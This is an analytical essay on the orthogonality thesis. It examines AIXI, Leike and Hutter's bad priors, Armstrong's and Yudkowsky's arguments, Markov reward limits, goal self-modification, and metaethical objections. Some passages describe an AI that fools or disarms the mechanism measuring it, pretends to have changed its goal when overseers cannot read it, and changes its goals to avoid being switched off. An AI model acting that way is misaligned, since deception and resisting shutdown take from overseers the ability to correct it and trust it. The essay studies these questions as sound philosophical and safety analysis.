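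It would be better to attach the goal to the sand itself, but AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs that may have nothing in common except their output. One program might calculate the positions of atoms, while another might produce the same images by a shortcut that contains nothing recognisable as a grain. A rule for counting grains would have to find them in every such program. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) takes a more modest approach. The agent first learns a model of its environment, then applies a utility function to variables in that model, including ones it can't observe directly. The paper tests this in worlds that consist of a few true-or-false variables, where it is fairly easy to say which variable the goal is about.

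A defender who claims only logical possibility, however, can give the agent the right model. The machine with the press already has a goal about real paperclips, because its model contains paperclips. Armstrong suggests a computer of unlimited power that sits outside the universe, knows the laws of physics, works out the consequences of every plan, and advises an obedient agent inside. Such a computer could rank plans by the number of paperclips they lead to. Its goal is about the world, but it doesn't have to learn what the world is like. AIXI can learn about any computable world, but its goal is only about its own experience. Either example shows that great planning ability doesn't logically require a good goal. Describing an agent that can learn about any computable world and also has a goal about that world is harder, and Wyeth and Hutter's theorem doesn't do it, since it is still about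 histories.

### The choice of prior

AIXI's weights amount to a prior, the probabilities the agent holds before it observes anything. They depend on the reference computer U, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. If an agent only predicts a sequence it can't influence, changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no similar bound, although it had long been natural to hope that the choice of computer hardly mattered.

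Their main example is a prior they call dogmatic. They take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives it reward again after the first departure. They then choose the reference computer so that this environment starts with a very high weight. All other computable environments keep some weight, so the agent has not ruled any of them out. But while the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment looks exactly like a normal one, so no observation counts against it, and the agent could find out whether the punishment is real only by risking it.

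Suppose the punishing environment is a hundred times as likely as normal ones, and rewards run from 0 to 1. Departing from the policy is worth at most about 0.0099, because the chance of no punishment is only 1 in 101. If doing nothing is worth 0.02, AIXI will do nothing, even if pressing a button would in fact have given it a reward of 1 for ever. It is still AIXI, and it still maximises expected reward according to the probabilities it assigns.

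Leike and Hutter prove, in a corollary titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", that whichever reference computer is used to measure intelligence, there is an AIXI with a different reference computer whose score is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. One can also choose the measure so that doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. An older result is that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that the same holds for every policy, so the result does not distinguish AIXI. Their proof uses the fact that for any policy and any rival, there is an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival at the point where the two first differ. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

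Making the agent explore more is a partial remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter point out that one agent with a guarantee of this kind has to explore actions that it knows are very likely to be disastrous.

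*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, a 2025 preprint, treats this dependence as part of a refutation of the thesis. It argues that the reference computer is a kind of body, that it interprets everything AIXI does, and that intelligence therefore can't be independent of embodiment. The first part seems fair. But the thesis is about whether intelligence restricts goals, and an agent's body could affect how clever it is without affecting which goals it can have. A refutation would have to show that for some goals every choice of reference computer makes the agent stupid, and Leike and Hutter's results don't suggest this.

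These examples do undermine the simpler picture of a single intelligence that can be given any goal. In the dogmatic example, the agent's utility function must score the punishment badly. If the same agent had a different utility function, the threat may be harmless or even attractive. So a prior that cripples an agent with one goal can leave an agent with another goal perfectly capable. A defender of the weak form can choose a suitable prior for each goal, but then it isn't quite true that changing the goal leaves everything else about the agent's ability unchanged.

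### From a super-agent to a real one

Armstrong knew that AIXI was impossible in practice and offered a thought experiment to get from there to agents that could exist in our world. It goes like this:

1. Imagine a super-agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal G.
2. Ask it to design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish G there.
3. Because the super-agent is so intelligent, it will come up with the design that is most effective at accomplishing G.
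4. The resulting AI is a highly intelligent agent with goal G, and it could exist in our world even though its designer could not.

The last step is correct: the designer's impossibility doesn't matter, because whether a design works doesn't depend on who thought of it. The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. Unlimited intelligence guarantees that the super-agent will find the best design that exists, but not that this design will be highly intelligent. Abel's proof applies to super-agents too, so one that looked for a general formula in radicals for fifth-degree equations would fail. Similarly, if some undiscovered obstacle prevents bounded agents from combining G with great intelligence, the super-agent's best design will be mediocre.

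The super-agent wants results, so it might also build something that doesn't have goal G. If G is making paperclips, the most effective way to get them might be a machine that cares about something else and makes paperclips as a by-product, or a thousand narrow machines with no real goals.

So the argument assumes what it should prove. Armstrong says that if the super-agent can succeed, then the AI can exist. This conditional is true, but the only reason to think the super-agent can succeed is that such an AI is possible.

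Armstrong supports the thought experiment by listing what someone who denies the thesis would have to believe. One such belief is that there is a goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. Others are that a human society highly motivated to design such an algorithm would fail even if it had a million years, and that no pattern of training or course of evolution could ever produce one. He calls these "extraordinarily strong claims". They do sound strong, but he also says that the later ones all follow from the first, so the list doesn't give seven separate reasons to doubt the denial. For example, if no such algorithm can exist, a society will fail to build one however long it tries.

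A commenter on *General purpose intelligence* also pointed out that the claims are very strong if they concern a particular goal picked in advance, but a critic needs them to hold for only one goal, whichever it is. For example, if each of a million goals had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being unavailable to efficient agents, at least one would almost certainly be unavailable. Defenders of the thesis usually make the same kind of argument from the number of possible minds, and both versions are flawed because the chances may not be independent. Even if they are, the expected number of exceptions is only ten in a million, which is compatible with a thesis about "more or less any" goal.

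One item on the list gives the argument some independent support. If the thesis were false, a human society with great resources and a strong motivation to achieve G would be unable to do so. Armstrong thinks this runs counter to everything we know about human nature, and he is probably right. But here he is relying on experience of what people can do instead of reasoning about super-agents. He writes in the paper that his results cannot "prove" the thesis for agents we could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

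Arbital's article has the same gap but describes it more openly. It reports that, by early 2017, researchers had specified agents that can reason about and rewrite themselves while keeping whatever goal they started with. Whether reflection would change the goals of other agents is a separate dispute. The specified agents need computing time that grows roughly as a double exponential, something like 2^(2^n) for a proposition of size n. At n = 10, this is already a 309-digit number. Anyone who thinks that all AIs will end up valuing sapient life must therefore claim that people could make this kind of design efficient for that goal but never for paperclips. The article offers no reason to expect such a difference, and nobody else seems to have one, but the lack of a known obstacle is weaker evidence than an efficient design would be.

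### The payment argument

Yudkowsky's argument about the aliens who pay for paperclips is an attempt to fill this gap with agents that plainly do fit inside the universe, namely people. It has three steps:

1. People could find good plans for making paperclips if the aliens paid them to.
2. The search for such plans is no harder for someone who wants paperclips for their own sake than for someone who wants the money.
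3. So an agent that simply wants paperclips could carry out the same search unpaid, and be at least as good at it.

This argument is much better than the one about the super-agent because it gives a reason to think the search is feasible with finite resources and makes clear which goals it covers. Arbital's example of a goal it leaves out is making a certain 512-bit code, computed from the exact quantum state of the whole universe, equal zero as often as possible. People would have no idea how to do this, however much they were paid, so the argument gives no reason to expect an agent that is good at it.

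The argument rests mainly on step 2, which assumes that the search does not depend on the motive. Part of this assumption is hard to dispute, since the number of paperclips a factory would produce doesn't change with the reasons of the person who asks. The other part concerns the ability to find such facts, and the example of paid people supports it less well. An engineer who takes the aliens' money didn't learn engineering for the sake of paperclips. She may have learned it because she was curious, liked being good at things and wanted her parents to be proud of her. Paying her redirects an ability she already has, but it doesn't show that the ability could have developed, or would keep working, in a mind that had never cared about anything except paperclips.

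A commenter on Arbital's article raised the related doubt that the argument seems to be about how hard it is to accomplish various goals, when the question is how hard it is to hold them. Step 2 could also fail if a system's ordinary behaviour has to reflect its goals, as Christiano suggests it may.

The obvious reply is to keep the engineer's abilities and change only the goal they serve. *General purpose intelligence* describes a way to do this. A man holding a gun to your head can make you work hard at almost anything without making you less intelligent. One could therefore combine the threatened worker and the gunman in a single program. The gunman's part can be simple, since it only has to measure progress towards G and punish the rest of the program when progress is poor. From outside, the combined system looks like an intelligent agent that pursues G.

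This comes close to being a construction, and it needs no unlimited computer. But the clever part of the program still has the final goal of avoiding punishment, which gives it a strong reason to disarm the gunman or fool his measurements if it can. As with AIXI's camera, it is easy to build an agent that pursues a measurement, and harder to build one that pursues the thing measured. Armstrong suggests that if the clever part is anything like a human being, it would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages sometimes side with their captors. That may happen, but it is a prediction from psychology rather than an a priori argument.

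For any continuous utility function over an agent's actions and observations, there is a logically possible agent that no other agent can outperform at maximising that function, on an average weighted by the first agent's own prior. Given a correct model of the world and a finite list of plans, the same is true of goals about the world itself, such as making paperclips. This proves the weak form of the thesis a priori for a very wide range of goals, but only as a claim about logical possibility. Extending the result to agents that could physically exist requires the further assumption that a planner's goal does not prevent it from economising on computation. The payment argument makes this assumption plausible for goals that people could pursue for money, at roughly human levels of skill, but it relies on empirical evidence from watching people work.

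## Goals that cannot be combined with high intelligence

An agent that maximises a utility function can have a very wide range of goals, but a thesis about literally any goal would have to hold for every goal. *General purpose intelligence* concedes near the start that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". Armstrong shows this without an experiment, by describing a few unusual goals and working out what follows from them. Defenders of the thesis use the same method, so they have little reason to reject the exceptions it produces.

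These exceptions are goals that a highly intelligent agent might be unable to have, keep, or achieve. Only an inability to have a goal strictly contradicts the claim that some highly intelligent agent could have it.

### Goals about the agent's own intelligence

Bostrom's example was a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, and Armstrong's is an agent that wants to be an idiot. Either would use its intelligence to get rid of that intelligence if it could alter itself. Armstrong allows that such an agent could start at any level of intelligence, but he doubts that it would stay there long or that an agent with this goal would have become intelligent in the first place. So a highly intelligent agent can have this goal, though perhaps only briefly. If it could not alter itself, it might stay highly intelligent for years without achieving its goal.

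A goal can also refer to intelligence indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who want it to be an idiot. These cases are harder to recognise. The goal "please my owner" doesn't mention intelligence, but if the owner is afraid of clever machines, this goal may have the same effect as the goal of being stupid.

Armstrong's most intricate example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. A Gödel statement is one that a consistent system of axioms cannot prove, though a stronger system may be able to, such as Con(PA) for Peano arithmetic. Suppose that an agent at each level of intelligence can prove whatever follows from some such system, including everything that agents at lower levels can prove. An agent at level 1 wants to prove the statement for level 2, but it can't, because even an agent at level 2 can't. If it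 improves itself to level 3, it may be able to prove that statement, but by then its goal is to prove the statement for level 4. The agent can still have the goal and work at it, but it fails at every level because raising its intelligence also changes the statement it has to prove.

### Goals too large to store or check

Armstrong also excludes goals that are too complex for an agent to use. If describing the goal takes five planets' worth of material, or checking it takes the agent twenty years each time, the agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale. This limit is physical, since an agent with unlimited memory and speed would not have this problem.

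For agents that are computer programs, reasoning alone gives a stricter result. A goal could specify, for every day from now on, whether to paint a certain door red or blue, and any endless sequence of these colours defines such a goal. All the programs that output a colour for every day can be put in a numbered list, because each program is a finite text. One sequence has the opposite colour to program 1's output on day 1, the opposite colour to program 2's output on day 2, and so on. This sequence differs from every program's output on at least one day, so no program can work out what the goal requires for every day. A program could refer to the goal indirectly, like the system Christiano imagined in the comments on Arbital's article, which wants whatever is written in a certain envelope. But for this goal, the envelope would have to hold an endless list.

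Large goals cause trouble for small minds much sooner. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), the writer Lincoln Cannon (not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) noticed that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* no longer called the constraints on his graph "weak". Bostrom still insisted that they should not obscure the basic point. Cannon replied that, strictly speaking, they defeat it, because a great many goals cannot be combined with a great many levels of intelligence. Cannon's *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* (2015) proposed instead that a simple mind can have only simple goals, while a complex mind can have simple or complex ones. This seems right, but it mostly affects combinations that nobody is arguing about. The hope that a superintelligence would recognize that making paperclips is pointless concerns complex minds with simple goals, which Cannon's proposal allows.

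### Contradictory goals and required motives

Defenders of the thesis disagree about whether an agent can have a contradictory goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Arbital's article excludes this goal as infeasible. Armstrong says in a footnote to *General purpose intelligence* that agents can have logically impossible goals, such as disproving modus ponens, the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q". An intelligent agent would soon realise that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which he says mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

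Whether an intelligent agent can pursue a contradictory goal depends largely on how hard the contradiction is to detect. Suppose the goal is to make the number of apples both even and odd. Its utility function would assign 1 to outcomes where the number is both and 0 to all others. Every plan then scores 0, so an agent that understands the goal has no reason to prefer one plan to another, and its behavior looks like that of an agent that wants nothing. An intelligent agent would notice this contradiction immediately. But it could spend centuries looking for a general formula in radicals for fifth-degree equations, as mathematicians did before Abel proved that none exists.

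A goal can also be impossible to achieve without being contradictory. Geraschenko asked about an agent that wants as much phlogiston as possible. Phlogiston is a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. People learned from experiments that it does not exist, so the example is not an a priori exception to orthogonality.

Some goals specify the agent's motive. Arbital's example is to "make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips", where "terminal" means "final". If making paperclips is the agent's final goal, the agent values it as an end in itself and has no other reason to do it. If the agent makes them for another reason, such as keeping a promise, making them is only a means. So no agent can have this goal, whatever its intelligence.

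The example is easy to adapt so that it excludes only intelligent agents. One such goal is to make paperclips purely because one has never been able to think of anything else to do. A very simple machine might have this goal, but a highly intelligent agent, which can think of many things to do, could not. This contradicts the claim that any goal can be combined with high intelligence, and the contradiction follows from the meanings of the words. But the example is something of a cheat, because the goal includes a description of a limited mind.

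Arbital's article deals with such cases by limiting the thesis to goals that are about results and do not require a particular way of thinking. That is reasonable, but it also excludes some goals that aren't contrived. For instance, many people would like a machine to help them because it cares about them and not because it expects a reward.

### Circular preferences

Suppose an agent prefers a red paperclip to a blue one, a blue one to a green one, and a green one to a red one. If a utility function U represented these preferences, then:

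U(red) > U(blue) > U(green) > U(red),

and so U(red) > U(red), which is impossible.

If an agent can take any one of three paperclips of different colours, but would always rather have one of the others, then no choice is best. This proves a priori that no utility function over the three colours represents the agent's preferences.

We need further premises to show that an agent with circular preferences would do badly in life. The usual argument is that someone could exploit it. Suppose the agent has a red paperclip and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. A trader offers it green for red, then blue for green, then red for blue. The agent accepts each time and ends up with its original paperclip and three cents less, and the trader can begin again. But this argument assumes that such a trader exists and that the agent never looks ahead. An intelligent agent might foresee the result and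 refuse the first trade. Many intelligent people probably have circular preferences about things like what to eat for lunch.

The proof can also be avoided, because any agent that makes a finite number of decisions maximises some utility function, as an early draft of *General purpose intelligence* points out. For example, the function could assign 1 if the agent always makes the "correct" decision, whatever that is, and 0 otherwise. For the agent with the paperclips, the function would score whole series of trades instead of colours, and give the top score to a series in which the agent accepts every swap it prefers. This removes the contradiction, but the goal is now to trade in circles, and a highly intelligent agent could certainly have that goal. By the same reasoning, a stone perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards lying still. If "goal" is defined this broadly, the thesis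 is easier to defend, but we learn very little from it about agents that plan.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Researchers often specify an agent's task with a reward function. This function is usually Markov, meaning that each reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov reward functions cannot express some very simple tasks.

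Their main example has two states and two actions, which can be pictured as two rooms that each have a red button and a blue one. The agent presses one button in each room, and its task is to press two different colours. The rewards are a for red and b for blue in the first room, and c for red and d for blue in the second.

| What the agent presses | Total reward | Does it do the task? |
|---|---|---|
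| Red, then blue | a + d | Yes |
| Blue, then red | b + c | Yes |
| Red, then red | a + c | No |
| Blue, then blue | b + d | No |

The first two totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the last two. So the two correct runs cannot both score higher than the two incorrect ones, whatever numbers we choose. Giving less weight to later rewards doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor in every row. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid has the same problem, because whether it is right to go north now depends on which way the agent went before.

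Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are by generating random tasks, 200 at a time, in tiny environments that mostly had four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable behaviors. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the tasks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which Markov rewards can express tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

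Pressing two different buttons is easy even for a small child. The difficulty comes from the notation, and it disappears if the description of the second room includes the colour the agent has already pressed. Abel and colleagues deliberately kept the states fixed and left rewards that depend on history for later work. A utility function over whole histories can also express the task. Their theorem therefore limits one way of giving an agent a goal, much as AIXI's restriction to reward signals does, and it does not affect the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. It does refute the casual claim that engineers can give any goal to any learning system.

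### Compatible in some environments but not in others

Whether an agent can keep a goal may depend on who else is around. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue against the claim that intelligence and goals can be combined freely in every environment, but not against the claim that they can be in some. The paper opens with a story:

1. Programmers build a machine of less than human intelligence that cares only about paperclips. It makes itself smarter in order to produce more of them. When it reaches roughly human level, the programmers become frightened and ask what it can do to reassure them.
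2. It considers promising to look after them. But once it no longer feared being turned off, it would have no reason to keep the promise, and the programmers would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes.
3. Other people might still turn it off, so it changes the weights to a third each for paperclips, the programmers and the rest of humanity. It also makes its code easier to read, and gives itself a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail.
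4. Eventually it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to.

The machine judges each change by the goal it has at the time. Suppose that if it keeps its original goal, it has a 1% chance of surviving to make a trillion paperclips, for an expected total of 10 billion. If it changes its goal to care about the programmers too, it has a 90% chance of surviving to make half a trillion, for an expected total of 450 billion. A paperclip maximiser that can do this calculation will therefore change its goal. A less intelligent machine might not see the advantage. This is why Miller and colleagues treat the story as a challenge to orthogonality and not just as a case of an agent failing to keep its goal.

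A reviewer objected that the machine could adopt the better behaviour without changing its goal. Miller and colleagues answered with a villain who has a gun and a "neuroscanner" that can read utility functions. He will shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it changes its goal, so changing the goal is part of the best behaviour. The example works, but it shows that the argument depends heavily on others being able to see, at least partly, what an agent wants. If they can't, the machine does better by pretending to have changed its goal.

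Another reviewer, whose comments appear with *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, pointed out that some agents might not need to change their goals. An agent that follows updateless decision theory acts on whatever policy would have been best to adopt in advance, so it can keep a promise that it would now do better to break, without valuing promises for their own sake. The paper's final version leaves this theory aside. The theory would probably help with promises and threats, but not with the neuroscanner, since the villain punishes the agent for having the goal, however it behaves.

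An agent can also make a series of sensible changes to its goals that together lead to disaster by its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and agree to value both objects equally. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants there to be no paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that it would never accept a later one that was bad by its original goal, though its ally might then have trusted it less.

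The paper's most extreme case is an environment where many equally advanced agents compete for scarce resources, any slight disadvantage is fatal, and nobody coordinates to reduce the competition. Agents that care more about being good allies or dangerous enemies get more resources, so the survivors care almost entirely about this and hardly at all about their original goals. Miller and colleagues say that such agents might all end up with nearly the same goal, but they give reasons to doubt it. If aggressive agents do well against passive ones and badly against one another, a mixture of the two could last indefinitely. Agents that shared a goal might also cooperate more easily, which would end the competition that had made them alike.

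The claim about every environment is unlikely to hold, because for almost any goal one can describe a world in which someone scans every mind and destroys those that have it. The claim about some environment is close to the weak form, and the paper accepts it, at least where the agent is by far the most powerful one. An intermediate question is which goals could last in the environments that machines will actually face. The answer depends on such things as whether people can read a machine's goals, which nobody can settle by reasoning alone.

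### Which restrictions are fair

Armstrong responds to the exceptions by narrowing the thesis. *General purpose intelligence* claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not unworkably complex and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. The paper considers only which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, not whether an agent could move from one to another. For agents that people could build, it defends an even weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals.

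Geraschenko thought that this kind of narrowing could make the thesis trivial. Some defenders had told him that circular preferences do not count as goals, but he argued that they then need to explain what does. If they count only the goals that powerful agents can have, the thesis is a tautology. If they count every goal that our current understanding of intelligence does not rule out, the thesis is probably false, because there are very likely other restrictions that nobody has discovered.

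Similarly, in arithmetic, "Every number has a reciprocal" is false because nothing multiplied by 0 gives 1. "Every number except 0 has a reciprocal" is true, and it is useful because it specifies the exception, so we can apply it to 7 without first finding the reciprocal of 7. "Every number that has a reciprocal has a reciprocal" is also true, but useless. Excluding the one known exception does not guarantee that there are no others, however. In arithmetic on a twelve-hour clock, where 5 × 5 = 25 comes round to 1, 2 has no reciprocal either, because no multiple of 2 comes round to 1.

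A restriction on goals is principled if people can tell from the goal itself whether it is excluded, and if there is a known reason why such goals cause trouble. Excluding circular preferences clearly meets both conditions, thanks to the two-line proof. Excluding goals that refer to the agent's intelligence mostly meets them. It also rules out some harmless goals, such as wanting to be as intelligent as possible, but this weakens the thesis only slightly. Excluding "unworkably complex" goals is more worrying, because the category has no fixed boundary. A defender could apply the label to any goal that turned out to be hard to combine with intelligence, which would protect the thesis from every counterexample.

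Yudkowsky replied to Geraschenko on Arbital that he didn't see why circular preferences mattered. Every argument he knew of that relies on orthogonality still works if we consider only agents without them, because these should still include a friendly agent and a paperclip maximiser. He was right about this restriction. The early draft of *General purpose intelligence* makes a related distinction between convergence and incompleteness, the claim that no superintelligence we design could have certain goals. Strictly speaking, incompleteness is enough to refute orthogonality, but the debate is usually about convergence. Excluding circular preferences, idiots and impossible apples doesn't suggest that intelligent agents would all want the same thing.

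Geraschenko answered that circular preferences were only an example, and he suspected that other goals might also be impossible to combine with high intelligence. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't rule this out. It shows that the conclusions still hold when circular preferences are excluded, but each further exclusion would have to be checked separately.

That check only has to cover the few goals that the conclusions depend on. The view that intelligence guarantees goodness is false if highly intelligent agents can have even one harmful goal. To show that people could build a nice AI, a nice goal must also be compatible with high intelligence, and this may be the harder condition to meet. Christiano said in the same comments that if orthogonality failed, he thought it much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. If it did fail for human values, someone could still save Armstrong's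 version by calling those values unworkably complex, but the thesis would then no longer support the conclusion that a nice AI is possible.

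## The opposing view that reason determines goals, and the burden of proof

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can make exceptions for odd goals, such as wanting to be stupid or to trade in circles, without losing much. Philosophers in a long tradition make a far larger claim against the thesis. They hold that reason can set ends as well as find means, and that anyone who reasons well enough will come to share certain ends, such as respect for other people. If so, a paperclip maximiser could become a superb engineer, but past some point its own reasoning would lead it to want something better. These philosophers were mostly writing about human beings, and their usual opponent is Hume.

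### Hume on reason and desire

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. You can learn by reasoning that there is a well behind the house and that the bucket leaks. These facts affect what you do if you are thirsty, but not if you want nothing. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions" (2.3.3).

He also argued that a desire cannot be unreasonable in itself. A belief represents the world as a certain way, so it is false if the world is different. Hume thought that a desire, such as thirst, represents nothing, so it cannot be inaccurate. He allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to drink a glass of petrol because she thinks it is gin, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. But he thought the mistake in both cases is in the belief.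 He could therefore hold that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's own finger.

If Hume is right, greater intelligence gives an agent more true beliefs and better plans but no new final goals. His opponents reject the premise that desires represent nothing. Many of them think that wanting something partly involves seeing it as good, and that people can be wrong about what is good. Hume's theory is therefore still disputed, and anyone who bases the orthogonality thesis on it has to defend it first.

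Hume also observed that writers on morality start with statements about what is the case and then switch to what ought to be, without explaining the change (3.1.1). Getting from "it is sunny" to "I ought to go outside", for example, requires a further premise, such as that it is better to be warm than cold. Arbital uses a weaker version of this idea. A paperclip maximiser needs to know only which action would lead to the most paperclips, which is a question of fact. It never considers what anything is worth, so it isn't expressing a low opinion of human life when it turns people into paperclips. According to Arbital, we could therefore watch such a machine succeed without learning anything about what is right.

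This is a good explanation of how paperclip maximisers and objective moral truths could both exist. But the gap between "is" and "ought" concerns which statements follow from which others. A critic can accept the gap and still think that intelligent beings directly grasp some truths about what ought to be, as they perhaps grasp the basic truths of arithmetic. The critic can also think that this changes what they do.

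### Ends that anyone who values anything must share

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), tried to derive moral commitments from the activity of valuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out her argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. They answer by relying on some description under which they value themselves, such as artist, citizen or friend.
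3. Such a role binds a person only if she endorses it on reflection. By endorsing her ends, she gives them their value.
4. Her ends therefore owe their value to her capacity for rational choice, which Korsgaard calls her humanity. If she values the ends, she must value that capacity.
5. Other people have the same capacity, so she must value it in them too, or be incoherent.

If the argument works, anyone who values anything must value people. Korsgaard's test case is a Mafioso who lives by loyalty to his family. He can't justify his conduct by principles that could hold for everyone, so in her view he falls short as a rational agent. A machine that valued only paperclips would presumably fall short in the same way.

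Critics of the fourth step object that what gives a thing value need not itself be valuable, just as an oven's heat makes a loaf tasty without being tasty. The fifth step is also hard to defend, since an egoist might value only his own capacity to choose. Korsgaard answers the first objection by saying that some standards belong to an activity itself. On her view, someone who ignores the moral law fails at acting, just as a building that can't shelter anyone fails as a house. David Enoch replied in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) that one could decline to be an agent and instead be a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but doesn't aim at whatever Korsgaard says agents must aim at. A paperclip maximiser could therefore be a shmagent and keep its goal.

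A simpler difficulty with using Korsgaard against the orthogonality thesis is that Mafiosi exist. Having incoherent attitudes doesn't prevent someone from existing, and "he believes both that it is raining and that it is not" is a consistent description of a confused man. So even a flawless proof that a paperclip maximiser's values are incoherent would not show that such a machine is impossible. For that, the proof would also have to show that this kind of incoherence makes an agent worse at planning.

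Alan Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) assumes less. Every agent acts for purposes it regards as worth achieving, and it needs freedom and well-being to achieve them. Gewirth argued that it must therefore claim a right to both, and must grant the same right to all other agents because they have the same grounds for claiming it. According to *General purpose intelligence*, the computer scientist András Kornai considers this a worthwhile starting point for work on the morality of AI. A paperclip maximiser would accept the opening steps, since it can't make paperclips while switched off. But it can need freedom and well-being without claiming a right to them. To claim a right is to say how others ought to behave, and the machine only needs to predict how they will behave and plan accordingly. If it never claims the right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to accept the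 same claim from others.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith linked reasons to what people would want if they were fully rational, meaning that they had all the relevant true beliefs, had no false ones, and deliberated correctly. Correct deliberation includes making one's desires fit together better. For example, someone who wants to help several particular children might come to want to help children in general, because the general desire unifies and explains the others. Smith held that when people talk about reasons, they presuppose that all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. He didn't claim to have proved that they would. His evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that some bitter past disagreements, such as the one about slavery, have largely ended.

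All this evidence comes from human beings, who start with many desires in common. Requiring desires to be unified doesn't obviously help either. A paperclip maximiser meets that requirement very well, because it has only one final desire and all its others serve it.

Smith later offered an argument that doesn't depend on human history. An ideal agent is good at knowing what the world is like and good at getting what it wants, but these abilities can conflict, as they do in a father who wants to believe that his guilty son is innocent. Smith concluded that an ideal agent must have a strong desire not to let its other desires interfere with its reasoning. He extended this to the reasoning of its later selves and then to that of other agents, arguing that it would be arbitrary to stop at oneself. The first step is somewhat plausible even for a paperclip maximiser, which needs accurate beliefs,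 though it might want them only as a means. The extension to other agents is much weaker in its case, because it has a reason to treat its later selves differently: they will go on making paperclips, and most other agents won't.

### Moral truths that an intelligent mind would discover

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. A pseudonymous blogger, Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, builds a direct case against the thesis on it:

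1. Some things really are worth pursuing, and others are not.
2. A mind vastly more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would find out which are which.
3. A rational mind that sees that something is worth pursuing will pursue it.
4. So such a mind would give up paperclips for something better, such as pleasure.

The second step is stronger than it may look. A machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus, and would know that there can't be married bachelors. It wouldn't learn either by examining physical objects. If it can discover mathematical and logical truths, it would be strange if it couldn't discover moral ones. Evolution selected human beings for reproducing, not for doing philosophy, but it gave them a general ability to reason, which they have used to criticise some of their evolved instincts.

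Some people say they can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. Bentham's Bulldog replies that it is just as easy to imagine a being that denies evolution but reasons perfectly about everything else. Nobody expects a superintelligence to be like that, because the ability that makes it good at other subjects would also correct this mistake. Bentham's Bulldog is about 85% confident in moral realism and about 50% confident in the orthogonality thesis, and still sees an 8% chance that AI will end humanity.

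A commenter on the essay compared beliefs to a giant spider's web with many centres, each a coherent set of views. Reasoning moves a thinker along a strand towards greater coherence, but nothing marks out the true centre, so where the thinker ends up depends on where it began. Unlike false mathematics, false moral views don't seem to contradict themselves eventually. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning also lets people grasp deep truths that were nowhere in their starting beliefs. This seems hard to settle without an agreed example of someone doing so in ethics. But the reply does show that the realist has to defend more than the existence of moral truths, since there could be some that only minds with roughly decent starting points ever reach.

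The third step, from knowing to wanting, relies on something like moral internalism. In the strong version that Dung considers, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Dung reports a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely to reject internalism. Many internalists accept only a weaker version, on which the judgement is guaranteed to motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither.

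Even the strong version of internalism isn't enough for the argument. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and have no inclination to follow any of it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that she could exist. They say that when she calls something wrong, she isn't making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because she only means that other people call it wrong. Dung points out that they can say the same about a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies that the announcement was insincere or empty, but not that the superintelligence won't kill.

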